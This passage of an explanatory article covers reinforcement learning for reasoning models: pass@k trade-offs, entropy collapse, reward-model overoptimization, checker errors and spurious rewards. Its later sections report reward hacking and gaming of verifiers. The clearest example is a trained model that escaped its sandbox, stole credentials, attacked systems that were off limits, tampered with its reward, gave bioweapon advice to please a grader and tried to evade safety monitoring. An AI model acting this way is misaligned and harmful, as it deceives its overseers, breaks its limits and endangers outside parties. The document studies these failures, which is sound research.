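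Average pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500 rose by 9.8 percentage points across five models, whereas ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5 points. Judging by their names, four of the five models had already been fine-tuned or distilled. The base models together left 538 problems unsolved, and the trained models solved 226 of these. But the total unsolved fell only to 350, so the trained models must have failed on 38 problems that their base models had solved.

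Those counts warrant some caution. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the count gives 86 unsolved problems before training, but the published scores imply 53. Some starting scores are also surprisingly low. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which should already be good at long reasoning, solved none of the AIME 2024 problems with one try per problem and only 16.7% with 256. If token limits or answer formats lowered the base models' scores, some of the gain may come from learning to finish and format answers properly.

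Even if the whole gain is real, it doesn't show how far a model can get by learning from its own samples. The teacher's 60 solutions are few compared with full distillation, but they still add outside information. A partial-credit reward also adds information, because someone has to write the test cases, but the model must still find the solution itself.

In Shan Yang's experiments, a teacher's full derivation raised the success rate on the problems it covered from 12% to 59%, but not on related ones. Cai and colleagues did see gains on new problems. Their teacher checked its work and explored several approaches in the solutions it wrote. Those habits could help on many problems, whereas the key step in a physics derivation may help on only one.

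### What AI proofs of open problems show

In 2026, AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics. The models had no published proofs to memorize, so these systems can produce new solutions. The dispute about reinforcement learning is over which part of the process makes that possible. Pretraining supplies known methods and results, reinforcement learning changes how readily the model uses and combines them, and a large search lets the system try an enormous number of approaches.

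Searching with a checker can let an unreliable model solve long problems. Suppose a proof takes 200 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It would write the whole proof correctly about once in 10⁶⁰ tries, but if a program checks each step and the model retries until it passes, it needs only about 400 attempts at single steps. Real proofs are harder, because a checker can confirm that a step is valid but not that it brings the proof closer to completion. A successful proof also doesn't show whether the model's chance of finding each step came from pretraining or from later training.

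OpenAI researchers mentioned more than one cause for the performance of an earlier model, which reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In an interview with Scientific American, Wei and Hsu described reinforcement learning as the training method. Hsu added that, toward the end, they had increased the model's thinking time from minutes to hours, with "surprising gains".

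A laboratory could measure what reinforcement learning contributed to a proof by giving the model from before that training the same search software, checker and computing budget, and seeing whether it also finds the proof. It would have to repeat this on many problems, because one success or failure could be luck. If the earlier model proved nearly as many as the trained one, most of the success would be due to the search and pretraining. It would be strong evidence that reinforcement learning had extended what the system could do in practice if the earlier model proved almost none.

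## What is lost as probability concentrates?

The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to 1, so training can make one response more likely only by making others less likely. Whether this does harm depends on which responses become less likely. In the four-answer example, D, one of the right answers, fell from 1% to 0.6%, while accuracy rose from 10% to 90%. Since any right answer counts, the model became more likely to solve that problem within any given number of tries.

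A language model uses the same parameters for every problem, so a training step that helps with one can hurt another. If each problem had its own model, small exact gradient steps on that problem's accuracy would never lower it, so pass@k couldn't fall at any k. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) proves this as a lemma and adds that small groups of samples can cause temporary exceptions.

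### When problems share a network

Suppose training updates the model on response y to problem x. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, write the effect on response y′ to a different problem x′ as

$$\Delta \log \pi(y' \mid x') \approx \eta\, A(x, y)\; \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) \cdot \nabla \log \pi(y' \mid x')$$

where η is the step size and A is the advantage of y. The dot product is positive if the parameter changes that favor y also favor y′. If it is negative, reinforcing a right answer to x makes y′ less likely, even if y′ is right too. Nguyen and colleagues call this negative interference.

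Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math models and a small Llama model on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Single-try accuracy rose steadily, but the success rate over 256 tries, averaged over four tests, fell below the base model's after about 300 steps and kept falling. Meanwhile, correct solutions generated by the base model became less probable. Between checkpoints, larger drops in that probability were correlated with larger drops in the success rate over 128 tries (pass@128). This correlation is only suggestive, because a particular text also loses probability when the model switches to a different correct solution, and both quantities drift during training.

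The Qwen2.5-Math models solve some problems by writing code and others by reasoning in ordinary language. Reasoning in language worked better on the training problems, so the models used it more and more, until they used it most of the time. Code had worked better at first on the Minerva test, but the models largely stopped using it there too, and they solved fewer Minerva problems when given many tries at each.

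Nguyen and colleagues call the overall pattern "winner-take-all". The model learns mostly from problems that the base model often solves, because they produce most of the right answers. Rarely solved problems contribute little and are harmed by the interference. A low starting success rate can't fully explain this, since Chen Yang found that equally hard problems can end up with very different success rates.

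Their remedy, SELF, trains only on problems that the model's most probable response gets wrong. It also replaces the usual KL penalty with the forward version, which penalizes the model for giving up responses the base model used to write. These are the percentages of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved:

| Training | MATH-500, 1 try | MATH-500, 256 tries | Minerva, 1 try | Minerva, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
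| None | 59.7 | 96.0 | 11.6 | 66.9 |
| GRPO | 80.4 | 92.8 | 29.4 | 60.7 |
| SELF | 79.8 | 97.8 | 30.4 | 71.7 |

SELF lost little here, though on AIME 2024 it scored 25.8% on one try against GRPO's 28.0%. It doesn't always restore what the base model could do, since the 1.5B model still solved only 68.8% of Minerva problems over 256 tries, against 70.7% for its base model. The comparison changes both the choice of problems and the penalty, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

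### The No Free Lunch theorem

Liu turns this kind of trade into a theorem. In the model, a policy is a mix of strategies, and it uses the same mix on every problem. Each strategy has a fixed chance of solving each problem, and training changes only the mix. Suppose there are two strategies, language and code, and two problems:

| | Success with language | Success with code | Success with a 50:50 mix | Success with 90% language |
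|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 80% | 0% | 40% | 72% |
| Problem 2 | 0% | 40% | 20% | 4% |
| Average | 40% | 20% | 30% | 38% |

Language has the higher average, so training shifts the mix toward it. This raises average accuracy from 30% to 38% with a single try. With two tries the old and new mixes are equally accurate, and with ten tries the shift lowers average accuracy from 94% to 67%.

The theorem assumes "exclusive specialization", which means that each strategy can solve some problems that no other strategy can. Any change to the mix takes probability from at least one strategy, which lowers the success rate on the problems that only that strategy can solve. This is true even of updates that raise average accuracy. Liu also proves a version that allows the strategies to overlap slightly.

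Every change to the mix of strategies lowers success on at least one problem if and only if each problem can be given a positive weight such that all strategies have the same weighted success. In the example, problem 2 needs twice the weight of problem 1, because moving one percentage point from code to language adds 0.8 points on problem 1 and removes 0.4 on problem 2. With those weights, the gains and losses from any change to the mix cancel out.

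Training can lower the success rate on one problem without making the pass@k curves cross. Suppose the base model used language only 20% of the time, which gives success rates of 16% and 32%. Training it to an even mix changes these to 40% and 20%. The trained model does worse on problem 2 but is ahead on average for any number of tries, because its higher rate (40%) is above the base model's higher rate (32%), and its lower rate (20%) is above the base model's lower rate (16%). Liu proves that the curves must cross if, in addition to such a loss, the hardest problems depend entirely on strategies with below-average success.

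If one strategy is a generalist, probability can concentrate on it without lowering the success rate on any problem. Suppose the model can also reason in language and check the result with code, and that this solves problem 1 in 60% of attempts and problem 2 in 30%. This strategy isn't the best for either problem, but switching to it from the even mix of language and code raises the success rate on both. Liu gives a similar counterexample with three problems and three strategies, each the best at one problem. One of the strategies is a near-generalist, and probability can shift to it from the other two without lowering the success rate on any problem.

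Training may not shift probability straight to the generalist, though. If the mix starts at 45% language, 45% code and 10% generalist, the exponential tilt in Liu's model first moves most of the probability to language. Success on problem 2 drops from 21% to about 10.5% before it climbs toward 30%. Stopping the run early could therefore leave a loss that longer training would have reversed.

### Can the frontier move?

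If developers require every problem to keep some share of its original success rate, they limit the average accuracy they can reach. In the two-strategy example, keeping at least half of each problem's original rate allows an average of at most 35%, and keeping all of it allows no gain. Liu calls the set of best trade-offs a frontier and concludes that "reinforcement cannot widen the reasoning frontier" and can only move along it.

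This conclusion depends on simplifications in Liu's model, whose policy can't choose a strategy to suit each problem. A policy that used language on problem 1 and code on problem 2 would score 80% and 40%, with no loss on either. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw a language model learn to make this kind of choice. It also got better at carrying out both methods, which would change the success rates that Liu holds fixed. Liu's model fixes the set of strategies in advance, so it can't represent new ones, such as the shortcuts that Abdulsalam and colleagues saw emerge.

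The theorem explains how shared strategies can cause losses, but it can't settle whether training adds new strategies. Defining the set to include every procedure the network might ever carry out, however improbable, doesn't help, because a set that large would include generalists and the theorem's assumption would fail.

Liu analyzed published results for Qwen2.5-7B on Omni-MATH, a set of competition problems, and did not train any language models. With one try, the GRPO-trained model scored 14.9 points higher than the base model. Its lead shrank to 3.0 points with 64 tries, and with 256 it scored 0.8 points lower. Adding a diversity bonus to GRPO improved scores at every number of tries tested. Liu argues that this was possible because plain GRPO had fallen short of the frontier. That may be right, but without a separate measurement of the frontier, almost any improvement would fit this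 explanation.

### The entropy law

Researchers often track concentration through entropy, usually the average uncertainty of the model's next-token predictions. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and code without an entropy bonus or KL penalty. Entropy fell quickly toward zero, a pattern called entropy collapse. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 updates accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy.

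Accuracy R and entropy H followed a simple curve:

$$R = -a\, e^{H} + b$$

The constants a and b depended on the model and the training data, but not on which of three standard algorithms the researchers used. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point.

When entropy reaches zero, accuracy reaches its ceiling of b − a, and further training helps little. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.8, for example, accuracy would be 25% at an entropy of 0.6 nats and 47% at 0.1 nats, with a ceiling of 50%. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the loss of entropy as a feedback loop, in which a model with less entropy produces less varied outputs, so training finds fewer new successes and reinforces an even narrower set.

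Entropy falls when training raises the logits of tokens that are already likely. To a first approximation, the change in one step is

$$\Delta H \approx -\,\mathrm{Cov}\left(\log \pi,\ \Delta z\right)$$

where Δz is the change in each token's logit. If the model's favorite choice is wrong, entropy can rise at first. In the four-answer example, the first step takes it from 0.93 to 0.95 nats, and it falls to 0.43 by the time accuracy reaches 90%. In a test run with Qwen2.5-7B, Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed positive throughout, because the responses the model favored were usually the better ones.

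Later work doesn't support the curve as a general law. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Entropy dipped and then stayed near that level, while accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and ended higher than in a run without the bonus. This doesn't contradict the original fits, which describe runs where nothing holds entropy up, but it shows that a model can gain accuracy without using up its entropy. Across tests, the rank correlation between entropy and single-try accuracy ranged from −0.89 on a programming test to +0.63 on following instructions. The expected link between entropy and performance also didn't hold in *PaperGuide* (2026), which trained models to use tools for reading papers.

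Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, compared six training algorithms on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The algorithms' ranking by entropy didn't match their ranking by accuracy. GTPO brought entropy close to zero early in training but still scored 61.0% and 71.0% on MATH-500, not far below GRPO's 63.8% and 71.8%. The study had only one run per setting, so small differences in score are weak evidence.

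Liu derives a more general curve, in which b − R is proportional to e^{H/κ}. The constant κ depends on how many strategies are nearly as good as the best one, and setting κ = 1 gives the curve of Cui and colleagues. But Liu's H is the entropy of the mix of strategies, which can fall while token entropy rises.

### Which variety disappears

A single entropy figure doesn't show whether the model has dropped mistakes or useful alternatives. When the checker gives each response a definite verdict, Yu and colleagues split the entropy of complete responses exactly:

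$$H(Y) = H(R) + p\,H(Y \mid \text{right}) + (1-p)\,H(Y \mid \text{wrong})$$

Here p is accuracy, and H(R) is the uncertainty about whether a response will be right. In the four-answer base model, the three terms are 0.33, 0.03 and 0.57 nats, so variety among right answers makes up under 4% of the total entropy. Removing the wrong answers A and B while keeping C and D at 9 to 1 would eliminate about two thirds of the entropy without losing any right answer. Removing D as well would eliminate the rest.

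Right answers can also differ only in wording, so Yu and colleagues grouped sound solutions by their main strategy and calculated an effective number of strategies, e raised to the entropy over the groups. Two equally common strategies count as 2, while a 90:10 split counts as 1.4. All the trained models they could measure lost some variety, keeping 84% to 99.9% of the base model's effective number. GTPO kept the least at both model sizes and had the lowest success over 64 tries on MATH-500, 85.6% and 89.6% against the base models' 92.8% and 94.8%. In this case, very low entropy reduced success only slightly on one try but by several points over many.

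Concentration can also make a model's confidence less informative. Before training, Jin and colleagues' model gave its right responses clearly higher probability per token than its wrong ones. GRPO raised both probabilities but narrowed the gap, which was smaller still in runs with lower entropy. This matters to anyone who uses the model's probabilities to decide which answers to check.

### Sameness in open-ended writing

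A model loses nothing useful by always naming Canberra as the capital of Australia. But when someone asks for ten story ideas, ten versions of the same idea are a failure, even if each is well written. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a survey of output diversity, distinguishes sameness within one model's responses from sameness between models, which a user can't avoid by switching to another model.

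*CreativityNeuro* (2026) measured repetition within a model and overlap between models on a task in which models list words as unrelated to one another as possible. On average, 25.5% of the words each model produced were among its own ten most frequent. "Galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the 30 most frequent words for models from all three families tested, Llama, Phi and Qwen. On longer tasks, the paper's method of adjusting a model's weights reduced repetition within a model by only 2.4% for sentence-length answers and 5.5% for paragraph-length ones.

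Those measurements don't show which stage of training caused the sameness. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) lists training on synthetic data, alignment training and narrow training data as suspected causes. To separate the stages, *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. The first was only pretrained, and the other three were taken after supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization (which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model) and RLVR, in that order. Each version continued human-written stories from The New Yorker, a writing workshop and a self-publishing site.

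Human stories alternate between staying on a subject and jumping to another. In continuations of the New Yorker stories, these jumps were 8% less uneven than in the human stories for the pretrained model, 15% less after supervised fine-tuning and about 22% less for the final model. Surprise, curiosity and conflict also became less common, and neutral sentences became more common. The human stories from the three sources differed clearly in style, but this difference was more than 90% smaller in the final model's continuations.

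Much of the narrowing was thus present before any reinforcement learning, though the fine-tuned versions received a different prompt format, which may explain part of the first change. Li and colleagues also cite Kirk and colleagues (2024), who found that outputs were less varied after RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning alone.

A slight preference shared by many raters could have a large effect. If people prefer a familiar opening to an unusual one 55% of the time, the reward model formula gives the familiar one a reward 0.2 higher. With β = 0.05, the exponential tilt multiplies its probability relative to the unusual one by about 55. Nearly half the raters preferred the unusual opening, but the trained model would hardly ever write it unless it was far more common before training.

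### Remedies and their costs

If users will take several answers and check them, developers can train for pass@K directly. For a problem with success rate ρ, Thrampoulidis and colleagues write the gradient as

$$\nabla\, \text{pass@}K = K(1-\rho)^{K-1}\, \nabla \rho$$

With K = 8, the multiplier is 3.8 for a problem the model solves 10% of the time and 0.06 for one it solves half the time, which shifts training toward hard problems. But all the responses to a problem share the same multiplier, so on average the update still favors C over D. This kind of objective therefore doesn't protect rare solutions to a problem.

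It can also reduce single-try accuracy. In the example with language and code, the best mix for eight tries uses language 39% of the time. Compared with the even mix, this raises average pass@8 from 90.8% to 92.2% but lowers single-try accuracy from 30% to 27.9%.

An entropy bonus rewards the model for spreading its probabilities, but the right strength is hard to find. In tests by Cui and colleagues, weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, and 0.01 made entropy shoot up. A weight of 0.005 kept entropy steady but didn't beat the other methods. A KL penalty also held entropy steady, but accuracy fell. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) reports that a simple bonus often leads to incoherent text. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) explains that wrong responses far outnumber right ones, so a bonus for variety of any kind mostly spreads probability over wrong ones. Work cited in *Rethinking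 Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports that sampling at a higher temperature delays entropy collapse but doesn't prevent it.

More selective methods do better. Cui and colleagues restricted updates on the small share of tokens with the highest covariance between log-probability and advantage. Clip-Cov leaves some of these tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov penalizes changes to their probabilities. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics tests, with DAPO's higher upper clipping limit for comparison:

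| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| Higher upper limit | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

These gains haven't proved reliable in other settings. In tests by Yu and colleagues, KL-Cov had the best average of six algorithms on the 7B model but scored slightly below GRPO on the 3B model. In their 7B run with Clip-Cov, MATH-500 accuracy dropped from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps as responses grew to the length limit. Accuracy never recovered, because by then nearly all the answers were wrong and the model had little to learn from.

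Jin and colleagues found that tokens with positive advantages cause most of the entropy collapse, and they control entropy by reweighting those tokens. This agrees with the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, in which cutting the weight of correct answers to a tenth kept accuracy high whether the model had one try or 256.

Other methods reward rare right answers more than common ones. *Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) describes one called the unlikeliness reward. It can't help with answers that the model never samples. Rewarding rarity is also risky when the program checks only the final answer, since some right answers are rare because they came from faulty reasoning and luck.

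Kim and colleagues' own method changes the update instead of the reward. It shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that hurts the objective most, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original parameters. This favors parameter settings that still work when changed a little. In their analysis, that slows the growth of the gap between common and rare correct answers. They report that combining the method with GRPO and two of its variants raises pass@256 on mathematics while preserving single-try accuracy. Each update of this kind needs a second gradient calculation, so they use it only periodically.

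## What happens when the score misjudges quality?

Suppose the checker in the four-answer example has a bug and accepts B, a wrong answer, as well as the right answers C and D. B starts at 30% and C and D at 10% combined, so three quarters of the rewarded answers are wrong at first. With small exact gradient steps and no penalty, measured accuracy rises throughout training, from 40% to 90%. True accuracy rises from 10% to about 12% as A loses probability and C gains some of it, but then B takes probability from the right answers and true accuracy falls below 10%.

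A KL penalty would limit the damage by keeping B, C and D in their original proportions. With β = 0.23, the tilted distribution has a measured accuracy of 98% and a true accuracy of 25%.

Underrating a good answer does less harm here. If the checker wrongly rejected D, the model would lose one rare answer and still learn C. Overrating an answer is worse because training makes that answer more common, so each new batch contains more copies of it to reward.

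### The overoptimization curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall with learned reward models. Judging the true quality of outputs throughout training would have taken far too many human labels, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work in place of people. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a fine-tuned GPT-3 model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

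The gold score rose and later fell while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. Roughly, a describes the early gain and b describes how fast the proxy's errors reduce it. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

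Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for N up to 1,000, and it then predicted results well for N up to 60,000. Larger proxies were more robust to optimization. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the training, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. In these runs, a KL penalty acted like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

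Ordinary noise can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Then the expected gold score of a response rises with its proxy score, at the rate

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If quality and noise have equal variance, a response that scores 4 points above the mean is on average 2 points better in quality. Half the apparent gain is noise, but more selection still helps. The gold score falls only if the proxy makes another kind of error, such as overrating one type of response by a wide margin, as the buggy checker does with B.

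The gold model is also a neural network, from the same family as the proxies, and it labeled the pairs without noise. The experiment therefore shows the general pattern of overoptimization, but not how far a developer can safely optimize against a reward model trained on people's judgments. Methods that train directly on preference pairs also overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same curve used for reinforcement learning to their results, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

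### Newer reward models

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They assume that the quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If training moves the model a KL divergence of K from its starting point, the average gain in quality Δ satisfies, for every positive t,

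$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

Setting t = √(2K)/σ minimizes the right-hand side and gives Δ ≤ σ√(2K). This bound accounts for the square-root growth that the Bayesian reading of RLHF does not explain.

The data sets a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so the most they can do is identify the best of 2M draws, and the best of many normal draws improves only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Together the limits give

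$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million raises the second limit by only about 40%. It also means that developers should let the model move further from its starting point only as the logarithm of the data grows.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. A curve of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gold score. In the theory, the quality of each response is independent of all others, but a real reward model can generalize from one response to similar ones.

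Developers usually compare reward models by their accuracy on a fixed benchmark, but this accuracy is a poor guide to training results. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports scores for eight strong reward models matched to the language model they trained. Their benchmark scores ranged from 55.5 to 68.5, but the language models trained against them with PPO all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the highest-scoring language model. A benchmark tests a reward model only on responses collected in advance, so it can miss the overrated responses that training moves toward.

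Reward models can also pick up biases from their raters. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes the effect of raters favoring responses that agree with the user. Under the exponential tilt, agreement becomes more common if and only if the average of e^{r/β} is higher for agreeing responses than for correcting ones. High scores dominate this average. Suppose every correcting response scores 0.5, while 90% of agreeing responses score 0 and 10% score 2. Agreeing responses average 0.2, but with β = 0.5 the tilt still raises their share from 50% to 70%, mostly by making the few that score 2 more likely.

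### When the checker is wrong

Programs that check answers also make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of these programs. Mathematics checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same set of rewritten correct answers. Unit tests more often err by accepting wrong programs. On 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests. Language models used as judges also tend to accept too much, and some have approved a response consisting of a single colon.

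The effect on training depends on whether the model can learn to trigger the mistake. Suppose the checker accepts a wrong answer with probability ρ⁺ and rejects a right one with probability ρ⁻, regardless of how the model wrote it. A right answer then earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one ρ⁺, so the difference between them is

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

GRPO subtracts the group's average score, so random errors only multiply the useful signal by J before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Learning should slow down when J is between 0 and 1, stop when J is 0, and go backward when J is negative.

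Errors tied to something the model can write are far more dangerous. Egashira and colleagues deliberately built such errors into checkers for arithmetic problems. The table shows their results alongside those of other studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey.

| Error in the reward | Result of training |
|---|---|
| Flipped on 40% of questions (Qwen2.5-7B) | 72.0% on MATH-500, against 75.9% without errors |
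| Flipped on 30% of questions (Llama-3.1-8B) | Accuracy collapses |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% accuracy, against 85.6% without the error |
| Accepts any answer that opens with "Certainly" | Accuracy levels off at 64.3% |
| A judge model that stock opening phrases can fool | 94% of outputs become "Thought Process:" |

Egashira and colleagues found that the damage from a trigger grew with the product of its starting frequency and its advantage. The first gradient step in the four-answer example depends on the same product. In their test, a trigger that worked only half the time did no harm because its advantage was too small.

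Llama's collapse doesn't fit the simple formula, since flipping 30% of rewards still leaves J at 0.4. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also finds large differences between models. It replaced some correct answer keys with the model's most common wrong answer. Qwen tolerated up to 70% wrong keys in mathematics and science. Llama got worse once half the keys were wrong, and so did Qwen on graph problems.

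Weak tests don't always ruin a model. One study in the survey trained on programming problems whose original tests accepted some wrong programs. These tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2 points. The model evidently hadn't learned a general way to pass the tests with wrong programs.

### Passing the check without doing the task

A checker can work as designed and still accept answers that don't do the task. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models logic puzzles that asked for a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". The checker tested only whether the output gave the right label for every example. Models trained with RLVR often passed by listing each example with its label instead of finding a rule. Helff and colleagues saw this in GPT-5 and Olmo 3 but not in GPT-4o, GPT-4.5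 or Ministral, which were not trained with RLVR. The two groups differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone doesn't show that RLVR caused the behavior. But the survey also covers a training run in which the checker's score and the true score diverged from about step 250.

Guessing is a milder version of the same problem. Suppose a model writes out its reasoning on hard multiple-choice questions with four options, runs out of tokens on most of them, and gets 20% right. Guessing immediately would get 25% right on average, so training would favor guessing. *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026) measures a related effect in a model that draws a box around the object a user needs. After training that rewarded only the box's position, the model named the wrong kind of object for 7.9% of its correct boxes, up from 6.5%. The increase is small but statistically significant, and the model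 had already learned from examples of sound reasoning.

The best-documented case of effects outside the task comes from Anthropic. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's production training environments that they knew were hackable. They wanted to see what a real training run might produce if nobody worked to prevent reward hacking, which means earning reward by cheating instead of doing the task as intended. The model learned to cheat in training and went much further in tests it hadn't trained on.

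In simulated security exercises, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organizations' systems to get an answer key. In one exercise, the instructions said that it had access to the real internet and that outside targets were off limits. It described outside infrastructure as real, then attacked it anyway. The model also tampered with its own reward, gave advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader, and tried to get around safety monitoring. In its written reasoning during these episodes, it focused strongly on satisfying the grader or scoring well.

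When a test had no clear grader and no way to score well by misbehaving, the model appeared aligned. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or pursue reward beyond the current task. Many standard tests of a model's conduct contain nothing that looks like a grader, so the problem is hard to detect.

The starting checkpoint never carried out an unauthorized attack. Comparing it with the trained model doesn't by itself separate the effect of cheating from the effect of a large amount of further reinforcement learning. A training run on repaired environments could separate the two. Qi and colleagues tentatively call reward hacking a plausible risk factor in recent real security incidents involving AI models. Anthropic's own assessment of such incidents found no single root cause.

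### Gains from random rewards

The failures so far come from scores that reward the wrong thing. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *Spurious Rewards* that even a score with no information can raise accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% on MATH-500, with GRPO for 300 steps under different rewards.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 points |
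| The majority answer from 64 earlier attempts | +27.1 |
| An answer known to be wrong | +24.1 |
| Chance (a coin flip) | +21.4 |
| Putting an answer in the required box | +13.8 |

Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly gained nothing from the coin flips or wrong answers, and some got worse.

Rewarding a wrong answer can still carry information, because many wrong answers come from mostly sound work. The effect of a coin-flip reward is harder to explain. The reward is unrelated to the response, so each response's average advantage is zero and the updates should cancel out. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping. With a 20% limit on changes to a token's probability, a token at 0.9 can reach the lower limit of 0.72 but not the upper limit of 1.08, since no probability can exceed 1. Clipping therefore restricts only decreases for very likely tokens, and their probability grows on average.

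This helps if the model's habits are good. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it had no way to run it. Those solutions were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. Training with spurious rewards raised the share with code above 90%. Simply making the model open with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points, but the same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%. When the researchers removed clipping, accuracy rose in some runs and fell in others, apparently by chance.

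Part of the gain also comes from a low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several reinforcement learning papers, including this one, understated their models' starting scores compared with official and standardized results. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) finds that Qwen's official chat format sharply lowers the base model's accuracy. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao's team reports that a prompt of meaningless placeholder text raises the model's score by 19.4% without any training. A two-token opening had a similar effect on Olmo.

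*Reasoning or Memorization?* offers another explanation, that the test problems had leaked into Qwen's pretraining data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that the training makes the model retrieve stored answers. But *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found gains from spurious rewards on two kinds of task for a Llama model that almost never wrote code, so neither Qwen's data nor its tendency to write Python can fully explain why spurious rewards work.

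Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, agree that clipping makes outputs less varied but find that lower variety alone doesn't improve accuracy. They explain gains by the model's starting accuracy instead. A stronger model writes fewer wrong answers, so rewards assigned by coin flip go to wrong answers less often.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested these accounts on newly generated arithmetic problems, which can't have leaked into the training data. They used two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of ordinary pretraining and one from shortly after the start of mid-training. They trained both on the same stored responses with the same random rewards, in 16 runs per combination.

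| Source of the responses | Model trained | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining checkpoint | Pretraining checkpoint | 2.5% | +0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Pretraining checkpoint | Mid-training checkpoint | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Pretraining checkpoint | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Mid-training checkpoint | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

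The later checkpoint gained more from the same set of responses, so the difference must come from something in the model rather than the quality of the responses. In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the problems with random tokens. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a math problem, one run still improved from 20.5% to 68.5% accuracy. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%.

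The average results are much worse than the best runs. Random rewards push the model in a random direction, and a few of those directions happen to bring out a skill it already has. Finding the run that reached 80% requires an answer key, so random rewards can't replace a checker. They are useful as a control. When a new reward improves Qwen, researchers should test whether random rewards improve it too.

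### The model as its own scorer

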